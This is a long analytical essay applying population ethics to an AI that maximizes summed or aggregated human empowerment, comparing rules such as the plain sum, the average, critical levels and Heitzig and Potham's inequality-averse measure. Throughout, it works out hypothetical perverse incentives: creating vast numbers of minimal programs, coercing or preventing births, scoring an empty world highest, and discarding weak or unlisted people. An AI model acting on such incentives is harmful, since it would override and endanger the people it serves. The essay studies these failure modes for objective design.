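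Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems require that making good lives even better can make up for someone else's negative welfare. He thinks such trades are immoral, so he doesn't see failing this requirement as a flaw in a theory. Other philosophers question the assumption that a finite chain of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Without that assumption, a rule that ranks some goods above any quantity of others can meet every condition. This objection fails for empowerment, because 190 steps of a tenth of a bit lead from 20 bits to 1.

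Arrhenius's proof doesn't apply directly to total empowerment, because two of his conditions involve lives with negative welfare and empowerment can't be negative. But the mere addition argument doesn't need negative values, so a designer who wants to combine empowerments into one score still has to give up one of Parfit's three beliefs.

Results like these led some researchers to doubt that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should be a requirement at all. In 2021, 29 of them published the joint statement by Zuber and colleagues that lists the distorting factors above. The signatories, who include Tännsjö, Arrhenius's fellow population ethicist John Broome and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, agree on three claims:

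- A theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may settle which one to accept.

The statement doesn't endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view, and its signatories disagree about why the three claims are true. Some accept the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. The statement also reports that Parfit later called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake. In 2017 he wrote that one can't reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

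A designer could reasonably cite the statement to argue that total empowerment shouldn't be rejected just because it has its own Repugnant Conclusion. But some of the signatories' reasons depend on practical limits. They note that the Repugnant Conclusion assumes populations with no upper bound, and that theories which disagree about it may agree on every choice anyone will actually face. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, similarly argue that its practical importance is overstated. This is plausible for governments, whose policies change the number of births by modest percentages. But an AI that can fit hundreds of millions of agents into a gigabyte chooses among populations that differ in size by factors of thousands or more, and at that scale the theories do disagree.

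### Zero bits and the level at which life is worth living

The total view depends on the zero point of welfare. Arrhenius defines a neutral life as one that is exactly as good for the person living it as something that makes their life neither better nor worse. Lives above that level are good for the people who live them, and lives below it are bad for them. This zero is hard to locate, but it concerns how good a life is for the person living it.

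Zero bits of empowerment means only that an agent's actions make no difference to the outcome being measured. A newborn in its parents' arms controls very little but may be content, while someone in severe chronic pain can still have up to 120,000 bits from an hour of typing. A 20-bit program presumably feels nothing. We can therefore learn little from the number of bits about whether an agent's existence is good for it.

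Parfit's A + Hell adds to A a group of innocent people whose lives are much worse than nothing, and who would kill themselves if their torturers let them. Everyone agrees that A + Hell is worse than A, and the total view implies this too, because these lives have negative welfare. But if each victim can switch a lamp on and off, total empowerment is higher in A + Hell than in A. An AI that maximizes total empowerment would therefore have reason to create such lives if doing so took few resources, while a utilitarian AI would have reason to prevent them.

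The total utilitarian can also argue that each person in Z has a life worth living, and so has something good that would otherwise be missing from the world. Without this claim, adding people would raise a number without benefiting anybody. An AI that creates a one-bit program can't defend its choice this way unless having control is good for the program or good in itself.

One argument for that premise, in line with Cannell's case for empowerment, is that control helps agents get what they want. This is a reason to give more options to someone who already has goals that matter, but not to create a new agent with goals so that it can have options. To justify creating one, the designer must also claim that satisfying a newly created preference improves the world. Shulman and Bostrom point out that one could attribute preferences to a machine simply because they help explain its behaviour,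 and that some ways of weighing preferences would then give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind.

Another argument is that controlling one's own life is part of what makes a life good, in addition to pleasure or success. Many people would agree, at least about human beings. But on this view, control doesn't benefit someone who is unconscious, or a program that has no life to go well. The designer would first have to decide which agents have well-being and then count only their empowerment, so who counts would still depend on welfare.

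The usual tests of an empowerment-maximizing assistant, such as moving blocks or fetching keys for one person, can't show where the zero should be. Suppose a designer subtracts 10 bits from every agent's empowerment before adding. With a fixed set of agents, this lowers every total by the same amount, so the AI would make the same choices. When the number of agents varies, the ranking can reverse. The 1,000 people with 20 bits now have a total of 10,000, and the 20,001 agents with 1 bit have a total of −180,009.

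### Utility monsters and a share reserved for humanity

A total can also grow at people's expense without adding anyone. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, someone who gains more happiness from any resource than everybody else loses by giving it up. It seems a utilitarian would have to give the monster everything, even our lives. Parfit doubts that this is a good objection, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, and we can't imagine such a life. He sees Z as another utility monster, but one that is easier to imagine because it consists of a very large number of ordinary poor lives.

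His reply to Nozick does not help total empowerment, because we can count an agent's bits of empowerment without imagining what its life is like. The single program with control of a whole gigabyte, described earlier, has as many bits as 400 million people with 20 bits each.

Hong takes it as given that sacrificing humanity to such a being would be wrong, and looks for a theory that agrees while still caring only about well-being. He finds that the total, average and prioritarian views (the last gives extra weight to the worse off) all imply Beneficent Replacement, and that critical-level views usually do too. His proposal, Group Prioritarianism, gives the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. It first works out the well-being of each group, then applies a flattening curve $g$ to each result and adds them up:

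$$O(X) = g\big(w_s(x_s)\big) + g\big(w_h(x_h)\big).$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_h$ are the shares of resources that go to the AI systems and to humans, $w_s$ and $w_h$ convert those shares into each group's well-being, and $O$ is the overall value. Because $g$ flattens, a group that already has a lot gains little from more, so at some point it is better to leave the rest to humans.

The share of resources humans get depends on the curve $g$. Hong supposes that AI systems produce 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If $g$ is the square root, the best split gives humans about 0.1%. If AI systems are 10,000 times as efficient, it gives humans about 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If $g$ is the logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the AI systems are.

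Hong assumes that AI systems can have well-being, and notes that this is an open question. His formula doesn't need that assumption when applied to empowerment, because machines already have bits. Suppose 1,000 people have 20,000 bits in total, machines have 8 billion, and $g$ is the square root. One more bit for a person then adds about 630 times as much to the score as one more bit for a machine. The AI would still create machines if a machine's bit took less than 1/630 of the resources a person's bit does, which may well be the case, but it would not let the human share fall to nothing.

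The formula by itself would strongly reward adding the first members of a new group. If no machines existed yet, a single one-bit program would add as much to the score as 283 more bits for the people. Hong avoids this with a separate principle that populations containing different groups can't be compared, so creating a new group never makes the world better. He admits that the principle has odd results. For example, it implies that the world has not become worse if a government splits one group into two by oppressing some of its members.

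This principle doesn't remove the incentive once the second group exists, because adding members to that group raises its total, and software agents are already here. The result also depends on which groups count. If each individual is a separate group, the principle becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those whose differences help explain large gaps in well-being, and says we have to check any list of groups against our judgments about fair distribution. An AI could not do that without a good model of those judgments.

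Reserving a share for humanity also doesn't protect any particular human. For simplicity, Hong takes a group's well-being to be the sum of its members' well-being. Summing empowerment the same way, an AI would still raise the human total if it took all 20 bits from one person and used them to create 21 people with 1 bit each. Hong discusses a related problem, in which a small group of royals competes with a vast group of people whose lives are barely worth living. He suggests that giving additional people less value as a group grows could avoid this, but he acknowledges that such views have their own problems.

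## How other rules for adding up power change the incentive

The plain sum is one of many ways to add up power. Philosophers and economists have proposed several others to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of excellent ones, and Heitzig and Potham derived one for AI systems. If the number of agents is fixed, maximizing the average leads to the same choices as maximizing the sum. If the AI can add or lose agents, the rule determines whether the AI gains from having more agents, fewer agents or only strong ones.

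### Four rules on one population

Take three people with 10, 10 and 4 bits of empowerment, so that two of them can choose among 1,024 options each and the third among 16. Here are four ways to score them, where $I_i$ is the number of bits agent $i$ has and $n$ is the number of agents:

$$\sum_i I_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i I_i, \qquad \sum_i (I_i - 5), \qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}.$$

The first two rules are the sum and the average. The third, the critical-level rule, subtracts 5 bits from each agent's empowerment before adding, so an agent with exactly 5 bits leaves the score unchanged. The last is Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse rule, in which the number $\xi$ sets how strongly the weakest people dominate the score. The table uses $\xi = 1$. Its scores, and the other figures in bits below, are calculated from published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

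| Change | Sum | Average | Critical level of 5 | Inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (10, 10, 4) | 24 | 8 | 9 | 3.96 |
| Add an agent with 1 bit | 25 | 6.25 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Add an agent with 10 bits | 34 | 8.5 | 14 | 3.93 |
| Remove the weakest person | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |

A newcomer with 1 bit, such as the program with a lamp in the cellar, raises only the sum. It lowers the average, which was 8 bits, and lowers the critical-level score by 4 points because the critical level is 5 bits. A newcomer with 10 bits is above both the average and the critical level, so it raises the sum, the average and the critical-level score. The inequality-averse score still falls, but only by about 0.02.

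Every rule except the sum gives a higher score when the weakest person is lost. That person has 4 bits, which is below the average of 8 and the critical level of 5, so the average and critical-level scores both rise without them. The inequality-averse score rises the most. When $\xi = 1$, the term $2^{-I}$ is one divided by the person's number of options, so the rule adds $\tfrac{1}{1024} + \tfrac{1}{1024} + \tfrac{1}{16}$ and gives a higher score when that total is smaller. The weakest person contributes 97% of the total, so the extra weight that gives the AI a strong incentive to help them also makes their disappearance count as a very large improvement.

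The result depends on the person being removed from the list of counted agents. If the AI took all their options but they stayed on the list with 0 bits, the scores would all fall, to 20, 6.67, 5 and −0.003.

### Where the inequality-averse rule comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive their rule from requirements that a score of people's power should meet.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P0, individualism | The score depends only on how much power each person has |
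| P1, anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount |
| P2 | The score changes smoothly, and rises whenever anybody's power rises |
| P3, independence | People with the same power in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher |
| P4, disempowerment focus | Adding an "all powerful" person leaves the score unchanged |
| P5, delay invariance | Delaying everybody's goals by the same factor doesn't change the ranking |
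| P6, inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score, provided the stronger stays at least as strong |
| P7, limited trade-off | Some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who started equal |
| P8, composition | When one person plays two unrelated games, the scores add |

P0 to P3 require the score to have the form $F\big(\sum_i f(I_i)\big)$. The AI applies a curve $f$ to each person's power $I_i$, adds the results, and converts the total into a score with an outer function $F$. P4 requires $F$ and $f$ to stay the same however many people there are.

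Delaying all goals by the same factor lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits, and P5 requires that this not change the ranking. The function $f$ must therefore grow exponentially with bits, be a straight line, or rise toward a ceiling in the form $-2^{-\xi x}$. The straight line gives the plain sum of bits, so total empowerment is still allowed at this point in the derivation.

Either P6 or P7 eliminates a straight line. With a straight line, moving one bit of power from a strong person to a weak one leaves the total unchanged, but P6 requires the total to rise. A straight line also has no ceiling, so a large enough gain to one person can always make up for a loss to another, which P7 forbids. P6 and P7 each rule out the exponentially growing curve too. This leaves $-\alpha(2^{-\xi x} + \beta)$, and P4 sets the constant $\beta$ to zero. P8 makes the outer function a logarithm,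 and the result is $P$.

The derivation does not fix the value of $\xi$. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose $\xi = 1$ because it protects a person's last binary choice. With this value, no gain to one other person who has at least 1 bit can offset reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. They also note that when people have many options, taking one from a person who has $k$ requires giving at least two to somebody else with $k$, or five to somebody with $2k$.

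The protection weakens as more people gain. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that gains to $k$ others who each start with 1 bit cannot justify taking a person's last bit if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, this covers gains to only one other person, and raising two others from 1 bit to 3 is enough to justify taking someone's last bit. Protecting each person against gains to eight billion others would require $\xi$ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

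### An infinite critical level and an empty world

P4 is meant to keep the most powerful people from weighing much in the score, since Heitzig and Potham's main worry is disempowerment. It seems harmless while the set of people is fixed, but together with P2 it implies that adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers the score. By P2, a stronger newcomer gives a higher score than a weaker one. By P4, as the newcomer's power grows without limit, the score approaches its value before they arrived.

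The critical level is infinite, so even the newcomer with 10 bits in the first table, who has four times as many options as someone with the average of 8 bits, lowers $P$ slightly. For $n$ people with $a$ bits each and $\xi = 1$, $P$ is $a - \log_2 n$, so each doubling of the population lowers it by one bit. Eight billion people who can each choose among a million options score about −13, which is less than the score of 1 for one person who can only turn a single lamp on or off.

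If the world is empty, the sum has no terms and equals zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so $P$ is plus infinity. An AI that could change who is counted could therefore do no better than a world with nobody in it.

Soft maximization offers little protection. Removing the weakest of the three people divides the sum inside the logarithm by 33. In their gridworld experiment, Heitzig and Potham set the parameter that controls softness to 5. At that setting, and with the formula's other exponents at 1, an AI choosing once between the two outcomes would pick the outcome without that person about $33^5$, or 39 million, times as often as the other.

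Heitzig and Potham assume a set of humans specified in advance, and they do not propose using the formula this way. With a fixed set, a person who dies is still counted, but with no power, so the score drops sharply, as it did when the weakest person fell to 0 bits.

The part of their objective that covers time has the same structure. Under another axiom, adding a final moment in which everybody is all-powerful changes nothing, so each additional moment with ordinary people in it lowers the score. An AI that could influence how long history lasts would have a reason to prefer a short one. Holding the number of moments fixed removes that reason.

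### What happens if possible people are already on the list

Suppose a designer tries to make births raise the inequality-averse score by listing a possible person in advance. The three existing people still have 10, 10 and 4 bits, and the fourth, who does not exist yet, has 0. Listing the fourth person lowers the starting score from 3.96 to −0.09. If that person is born and has 4 bits, the score rises to 2.98.

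The reversal is large because the unborn person contributes 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, while the three living people together contribute 0.064. Bringing about the birth would lower that sum by 0.94, more than fourteen times as much as making all three living people all-powerful. The AI would even cut the two strongest people from 1,024 options each to four if the birth required it, because the score would then be 0.68, compared with −0.09 if it did nothing.

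So the same formula either penalizes every birth or gives births far higher priority than the living, depending on whether the sum already included the newcomer. Heitzig and Potham don't propose using it either way. Each additional possible person adds another 1 to the sum, and the formula sets no limit on how many to include.

The two rules lead the AI to interfere in opposite ways with the couple deciding whether to have a child. Under the plain sum, the AI coerces them into a birth if they are less than 75% likely to choose one. Under the inequality-averse rule, it prevents the birth if they are more than 50% likely to want it. This second result assumes that each parent has 10 bits, one of which comes from this choice, that the child would have 8 bits and is added to the list only at birth, and that the AI averages over the sum inside the logarithm.

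A designer could drop P4 and put a constant back into the curve, so that the score is $\sum_i (2^{-c} - 2^{-I_i})$. This doesn't change how the rule ranks outcomes for a fixed set of people, but it sets a critical level of $c$ bits, and adding an agent raises the score only if the agent has more than that. At $c = 5$ the rule still rewards losing the person with 4 bits. At $c = 0$ it doesn't, but then an agent with 1 bit adds 0.5 to the score and an agent with unlimited power adds only 1. Two programs that each control one lamp therefore add as much to the score as a person with unlimited power, whereas under the plain sum it takes twenty of them to match a person with 20 bits. The more a rule favours the weak, the more creating weak agents raises the score, unless the critical level is high enough to prevent it.

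### The average

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, define the critical level as the well-being a new person must have for the world to be as good as before, if nobody else is affected. For the average rule, that level is the average well-being. Because the average changes as the population changes, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) says that the rule has no fixed critical level.

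An AI that maximizes average empowerment would gain by creating strong programs, but not one-bit programs, which would lower the average. Suppose it adds 997 programs with 20 bits each to the three people in the table. The average rises from 8 to 19.96, and each person's empowerment now counts for a thousandth of it. Taking every option from all three people would lower the average by only 0.02. If the three people were no longer counted, the average would rise to 20.

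Blackorby and colleagues reject averaging because of what they call stark trade-offs. It ranks a population of any size in which everybody is equally well off below a single person who is very slightly better off. Applied to empowerment, it ranks one agent with 10.1 bits above a billion people with 10 bits each.

Their second objection to averaging involves a family that can spend its resources either on a disabled child or on having a second child. Spending them on the existing child gives the parent a lifetime well-being of 6 and the child 5. Having a second child gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The average also includes Euclid, who died long ago and is equally well off either way. If his well-being was 4, the average is higher when the resources go to the existing child, at 5 against 4. If it was −10, the average is higher when the family has a second child,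 at one half against one third. Under averaging, what the family should do today therefore depends on how well Euclid's life went.

Under the average rule, whether a birth counts as good can depend on people it doesn't affect, even when nobody has negative power. Two villagers with 4 bits each consider having a child who would have 6. If only the village is counted, the average rises from 4 to 4.67. If a distant colony of 100 people with 10 bits each is also counted, the average falls from 9.88 to 9.84, although nobody in the colony will ever meet the child. An AI using this rule would have to know how much control strangers have before it could tell whether the birth was good, and it might reverse its answer after learning about them. The sum, the critical-level rule and the inequality-averse rule avoid this problem because unaffected people add the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

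### Critical levels

Blackorby and Donaldson introduced the rule with a fixed critical level in 1984. The reason for it, according to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), is that if the level is positive, adding lives with very low positive welfare makes things worse, so no number of them can outweigh a smaller population of good lives.

A critical level still leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, with agents just above that level instead of just above zero. With a critical level of 5, 1,000 people with 20 bits each score 15,000, and 150,001 agents with 5.1 bits each score slightly more. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* notes that some may not find this very repugnant if the level is high enough. That is reasonable when the level marks a good life, but an agent with five bits has 32 options and may not have a life at all.

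For the earlier pool of a million options without upkeep, the plain sum was largest when each agent had 1.44 bits. A critical level of $c$ bits raises the best amount to $c + 1.44$ bits per agent and divides the number of agents by $2^c$. At a critical level of 5 bits, the AI would create about 11,500 agents with 6.4 bits each, instead of 368,000 with 1.44. One agent holding the entire pool would give a higher total than two agents sharing it only if the critical level were above about 17.9 bits, which is about two bits less than the 19.9 bits that the single agent would have.

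A critical level leads the AI to make fewer, stronger agents when giving an agent more resources adds few options. It does much less to discourage creating agents with private memory, because their bits grow in proportion to their size. With a critical level of 5, 400 million of the 20-bit programs in a gigabyte still score 6 billion. If the designer raised the level to 50, the AI could give the whole gigabyte to one program with 8 billion bits and lose only 50 points.

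A designer cannot set the level high enough to exclude programs and low enough to include people if the measure covers the whole path of states. Over an hour, the fast program overwriting two bits of memory had about 7 trillion bits of empowerment, while the typist had at most 120,000. Any level that excludes the program also makes every living person lower the score.

The rule weakens the pressure to force births. For the couple in the earlier example, a child with 8 bits adds 3 points instead of 8. The AI would coerce them only if their chance of having a child were below one third, rather than below three quarters.

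### Removing people and scoring whole lives

Blackorby and colleagues point out that if average well-being is measured in a single period, painlessly killing anybody below the average counts as an improvement, as long as nobody else is affected. They avoid this by scoring complete histories and using each person's lifetime well-being. Killing somebody then shortens a life without changing the number of people who ever lived, so it no longer counts as an improvement.

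Empowerment describes power at one moment. Heitzig and Potham's rule first combines people's power within each moment, then combines the moments. In an appendix, they describe the opposite order, which first combines each person's power over a lifetime. They prefer their own order mostly for practical reasons, including that it shows the balance of power between generations.

The lifetime version's formula penalizes every year, more heavily the less power the person has in it, so leaving out a year raises the score. Without discounting, a person with 4 bits every year scores 0.68 over ten years, but 4 if they die after one year and the formula stops there. Counting the nine missing years as years with 0 bits lowers that score to −3.18, so an early death counts as a loss again. Blackorby and colleagues' remedy therefore works for bits only if the AI also has a rule for the years a person did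 not get to live.

### Rules on which extra agents count for less

Another family of rules gives each additional agent less weight as numbers grow. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) credits the idea to Thomas Hurka in 1983 and a full version to Yew-Kwang Ng in 1986. The number-dampened rule multiplies the average by a function $f(n)$ of the population size. If $f(n) = n$, the result is the sum, and if $f$ is constant, it is the average. Hurka wanted something like the sum for small populations and the average for large ones.

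Two other rules discount by rank. Theodore Sider's rule ranks agents from strongest to weakest and multiplies each score by a smaller factor than the one before. Rank-discounted utilitarianism starts from the weakest instead. The table applies all three rules to the same population. The dampened column uses an example from Blackorby and colleagues, in which $f$ is 1, 2, 2.6 and 3 for one to four people and stays at 3 after that. In the other two columns, each agent counts half as much as the previous one.

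| Change | Number-dampened | Sider's rule | Weakest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10, 10, 4) | 20.8 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Add an agent with 1 bit | 18.75 | 16.13 | 6.75 |
| Add an agent with 10 bits | 25.5 | 18 | 12.75 |
| Remove the weakest person | 20 | 15 | 15 |

On this population, the number-dampened rule gives the incentives a designer would probably want. It doesn't reward creating the one-bit program, it rewards adding the strong newcomer, and it lowers the score if the weakest person is lost. Sider's rule also lowers the score for that loss, and it limits how much any number of one-bit agents can add. But its score rises from 16 to 16.75 if the AI takes a bit from the weakest person and gives it to the strongest. If the sum starts with the weakest person instead, that transfer lowers the score, and the AI is again rewarded for losing the weakest person.

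Whether the number-dampened rule behaves well depends on how large the population already is. Suppose $f(n) = N(1 - e^{-n/N})$ with $N$ equal to 10 billion, so that $f$ rises almost in step with $n$ at first and levels off at 10 billion. Suppose also that the average agent has 20 bits of empowerment. A newcomer raises the score only if it has more bits than shown below.

| Agents already on the list | Bits a newcomer needs |
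|---|---|
| 800 million | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 6.9 |
| 30 billion | 16.9 |
| 80 billion | 19.9 |

With today's human population, the rule sets a fairly low bar for adding people but still excludes the weakest programs. By the time there are tens of billions of agents, it has become the average rule. As the number of agents grows, the rule gives less weight to existing people as well as newcomers. At 80 billion agents, each person's bits count for about an eighth of what they did when agents were few, so an AI that has already filled data centres with 20-bit programs has less reason to look after anyone.

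Blackorby and colleagues object that such rules attach moral significance to absolute numbers. Using one requires deciding which populations count as small and which as large, and they find it hard to imagine doing so without considering how many people the solar system could support, which confuses what is valuable with what is possible. A rule whose critical level changes with population size has the same problem. In their family example, the critical level is 0 for up to three people and 9 beyond that, and learning that Euclid had an identical twin reverses the verdict on the second child.

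The objection is also a practical problem for software, because an AI using the number-dampened rule has to know how many agents there are. A thousand copies of a program may be one agent or a thousand, depending on how the AI counts.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Critics of these rules also point to the Sadistic Conclusion, which Arrhenius named in 2000. A rule implies it if adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. In Blackorby and colleagues' example, the critical level is 30, so adding one person at −30 scores −60 and adding four people at 10 scores −80. The rule therefore ranks adding one miserable life above adding four modestly good ones.

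Empowerment can't be negative, so the closest equivalent compares adding a few agents who control nothing with adding more agents who control something. Starting again from agents with 10, 10 and 4 bits, each rule that discourages weak newcomers can favor adding the agents who control nothing.

| Rule | Score after adding one agent with 0 bits | Score after adding several agents with 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
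| Average | 6 | 5.71 (four agents) |
| Critical level of 5 | 4 | 3 (six agents) |
| Inequality-averse | −0.09 | −0.17 (seventeen agents) |

An AI using the inequality-averse rule would rather create one person with no control over anything than seventeen people who can each choose among 16 options (4 bits of power). An AI that maximizes the sum would never have this preference, because a person with 0 bits adds nothing to the total and a person with 4 bits adds 4.

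Blackorby and colleagues think the objection doesn't defeat critical levels. Anyone who accepts a positive critical level already holds that each added life below it makes the world worse, so they should expect enough such additions to be worse than one terrible life. The comparison also rarely affects what to do. If some available future has average well-being above the critical level, the rule ranks it above both of the bad ones. This second point is weaker for an AI whose score counts side effects, since it may be choosing between leaving one person powerless and leaving several people with little power in a world where most have a lot.

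They also describe a restricted version of the critical-level rule that uses the average when average well-being is between zero and the critical level, and the sum when it is below zero. Under this rule, a population made up entirely of miserable people never ranks above a population of people with good lives. They define the Sadistic Conclusion as such a ranking, and the average rule avoids it too. Arrhenius's definition is about adding people to those who already exist. On the bits in the table, the restricted rule still ranks adding the one powerless agent above adding the six weaker ones, because the average stays above 5 in both cases.

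Bossert and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Any rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it meets two conditions. First, it scores a population of $n$ equally well-off people at level $a$ by $f(n)(a - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a reference level and $f$ never decreases. The sum, the average, critical-level rules and number-dampened rules all fit this form. Second, it has the limit property, meaning that when enough people at one level join a population, the few who differ stop mattering much.

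Rules such as the average can prefer adding one bad life to adding many lives that are barely worth living. If a very large population already has good lives, adding one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing barely lowers the average. Adding an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living lowers it nearly to their level, and a rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must count that as a serious loss.

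A second theorem in the same paper shows that these rules also violate mere addition, the principle that adding people with good lives, without affecting anybody else, never makes things worse. Philosophers consider this a defect, but it is partly what the designer of an empowerment-maximizing AI wanted, which was to stop extra agents from raising the score. However, because the rules count some new agents as lowering the score, they give the AI a reason to prevent those agents from coming into existence.

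Some rules avoid both conclusions by violating the limit property. Sider's rule, for example, favors taking power from the weak and giving it to the strong. Another rule scores a population only by its weakest member. Under that rule, the three people in the table score 4. Adding a newcomer with at least 4 bits doesn't change the score, but it rises to 10 if the weakest person disappears.

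## How the list of counted agents changes the incentive

A designer who keeps the plain sum can still try to remove the AI's reason to create agents by limiting whose bits go into the sum. The obvious limit is to count people who are alive and leave out people who merely could exist. Under a sum, that limit does nothing. Somebody who doesn't exist controls nothing, so they have zero bits, and adding a zero leaves a sum unchanged. (The figures in bits in what follows are calculations from the definition of total empowerment, not results from the works named.)

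The three people in the earlier example have 10, 10 and 4 bits, and a possible fourth person would have 8. If the AI counts only the living, the fourth person's birth raises the score from 24 to 32. If the list includes all four from the start, the birth raises the score by the same amount, because the fourth person adds 0 before birth and 8 after.

Other rules are more sensitive to the list. Adding possible people to it makes the inequality-averse rule favour births instead of penalizing them. It also means that a critical level no longer reduces the gain from a birth. With a level of 5, the AI would subtract 5 bits for the fourth person whether or not the birth happened, so the birth would raise the score by 8 bits instead of 3.

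To remove the AI's incentive to create new agents, the list of agents whose empowerment is summed has to leave out those whose existence depends on the AI. A designer could draw up such a list in three ways, each of which closely resembles an idea in philosophy.

| List | Who is on it | Related view |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | People alive when the AI starts | Presentism, frozen at one date |
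| Unavoidable list | People who will exist whatever the AI does | Necessitarianism |
| Running list | People alive now, with each new person added once they exist | Presentism |

Person-affecting views hold that it matters morally when a person exists, or whether they would have existed anyway. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines presentism as the view that future people are "extra" and necessitarianism as the view that people are extra if their existence depends on our choice. On both views, the welfare of extra people doesn't matter in the same way as everybody else's.

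### Narveson's case for leaving newcomers out

Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) answers a common objection to utilitarianism, that it would oblige people to have as many happy children as possible. He replies that every duty arises because of some particular person, and that an act matters morally only if it makes somebody more or less happy than they would otherwise have been. Being born doesn't make a child happier, because there is no earlier or alternative state of that child to compare with.

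He illustrates the mistake with a king who promises the people of Fervia a great increase in their general happiness. A city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will rise, but no current Fervian will be any happier, because the king has only changed who counts as a Fervian. Likewise, an AI that sets up a cellar full of programs and reports a higher total has only changed which agents are counted.

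Narveson sets aside the indirect effects of having a child, such as the child bringing peace to the world, because they benefit people who exist anyway. The same distinction applies between agents that an AI builds as tools and agents it builds because their own empowerment adds to the total.

This reasoning is behind Jan Narveson's slogan about making people happy, not making happy people. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* treats the disagreement as being about the form of the utilitarian principle. Under an impersonal principle, we should increase happiness, while under a person-affecting one, we should affect people for the better.

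### People alive at the start

At first, the starting list works as the designer intends. A new program, organism or baby is not counted in total empowerment, so the AI has no reason to create one except to help the people listed.

A fixed list of counted agents empties as they die. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so unless people lived longer, the score would be zero after about 120 years whatever the AI did from then on, and it would have no reason to prefer one future to another. The AI would try to postpone this by keeping the people on the list alive. Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment, and he expects an AI that empowers others to help them towards health and immortality. If it succeeded, the list would last much longer, and the AI would remain indifferent to everyone else for all that time.

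About 130 million children are born each year, so thirty years after the list is fixed, nearly four billion people would have been born too late to be on it. Giving one more option to a listed person who already has 1,048,576 raises the total by about 0.0000014 bits. An AI that always picks the largest total would take every option from those four billion people to provide that one extra option, unless listed people depended on them.

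This can happen even if the listed people love their children. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives equal weight to a wide range of possible goals, so a grandmother's possible goal that her granddaughter does well counts as much as the opposite goal. The AI would raise the grandmother's power by letting her decide how her granddaughter's life goes, not by making it go well.

The AI could also create people to serve those on the list. Narveson foresaw a similar objection, that his view would permit increasing slave populations for everybody else's benefit. He thought it mistaken but said that discussing it would take too much space. His position does have a safeguard, since he held that we have a duty not to have children who would be miserable. He reasoned that a duty can be broken only if somebody exists toward whom it is broken. If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make his son happy,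 but if the Smiths have a child whose misery they foresaw, a person is suffering and they could have prevented it.

*Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends a version of the procreation asymmetry, in which we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would foreseeably be worse than nothing, but no reason to create someone merely because their life would be good. Empowerment measured in bits can't represent the first half, because it is never negative. An AI that counts only the agents on a starting list would be as neutral about creating people in torment as about creating happy ones.

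Even being neutral about creating happy lives has drawbacks. Pummer argues in *Adding Happy People* that morality is also about making happy people, and that we should add them if there were no downside. A designer could agree and still not want an AI to act on that view. A case Thornley discusses is harder to set aside. The present generation will live wonderful lives, but nobody will come after them unless one person accepts the small pain of a scratched finger. Strict person-affecting views imply that accepting the scratch is wrong, however many good lives depend on it. By the same logic, an AI that counts only the people on its starting list would let humanity end with the last of them if that gave one of them one more option.

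### People who will exist whatever the AI does

The unavoidable list ignores agents the AI could create itself, but it also leaves out most future people, because very few particular people are certain to be born. This is true even though many people will be born in the next century whether or not anyone switches on the AI.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from one egg and one of millions of sperm. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have been somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would very probably bring a different sperm cell to the egg.

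Any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so the share of people who owe their existence to it grows over time. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, everyone living in the community would owe their existence to the policy it chose. He asks how many of us could claim that we would exist if there had been no railways or motor cars.

An AI that reorganizes work, transport or medicine would have this effect much sooner, because almost every couple's day would run differently. The list also excludes anyone whose conception the AI could have prevented, even if it never would. The more the AI can do, the fewer future people are certain to exist. That leaves everyone now alive and the children already conceived. There are about 100 million such children at any time, so including them lengthens the starting list by a little over 1% and barely changes the date at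 which it empties.

Parfit illustrates the resulting problem with a community that can either deplete or conserve its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The people who live in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and if the community had conserved its resources, other people would have been born instead of them. So depletion is worse for no one who ever lives, but most people think there is some moral reason against it. The non-identity problem is the problem of explaining that reason.

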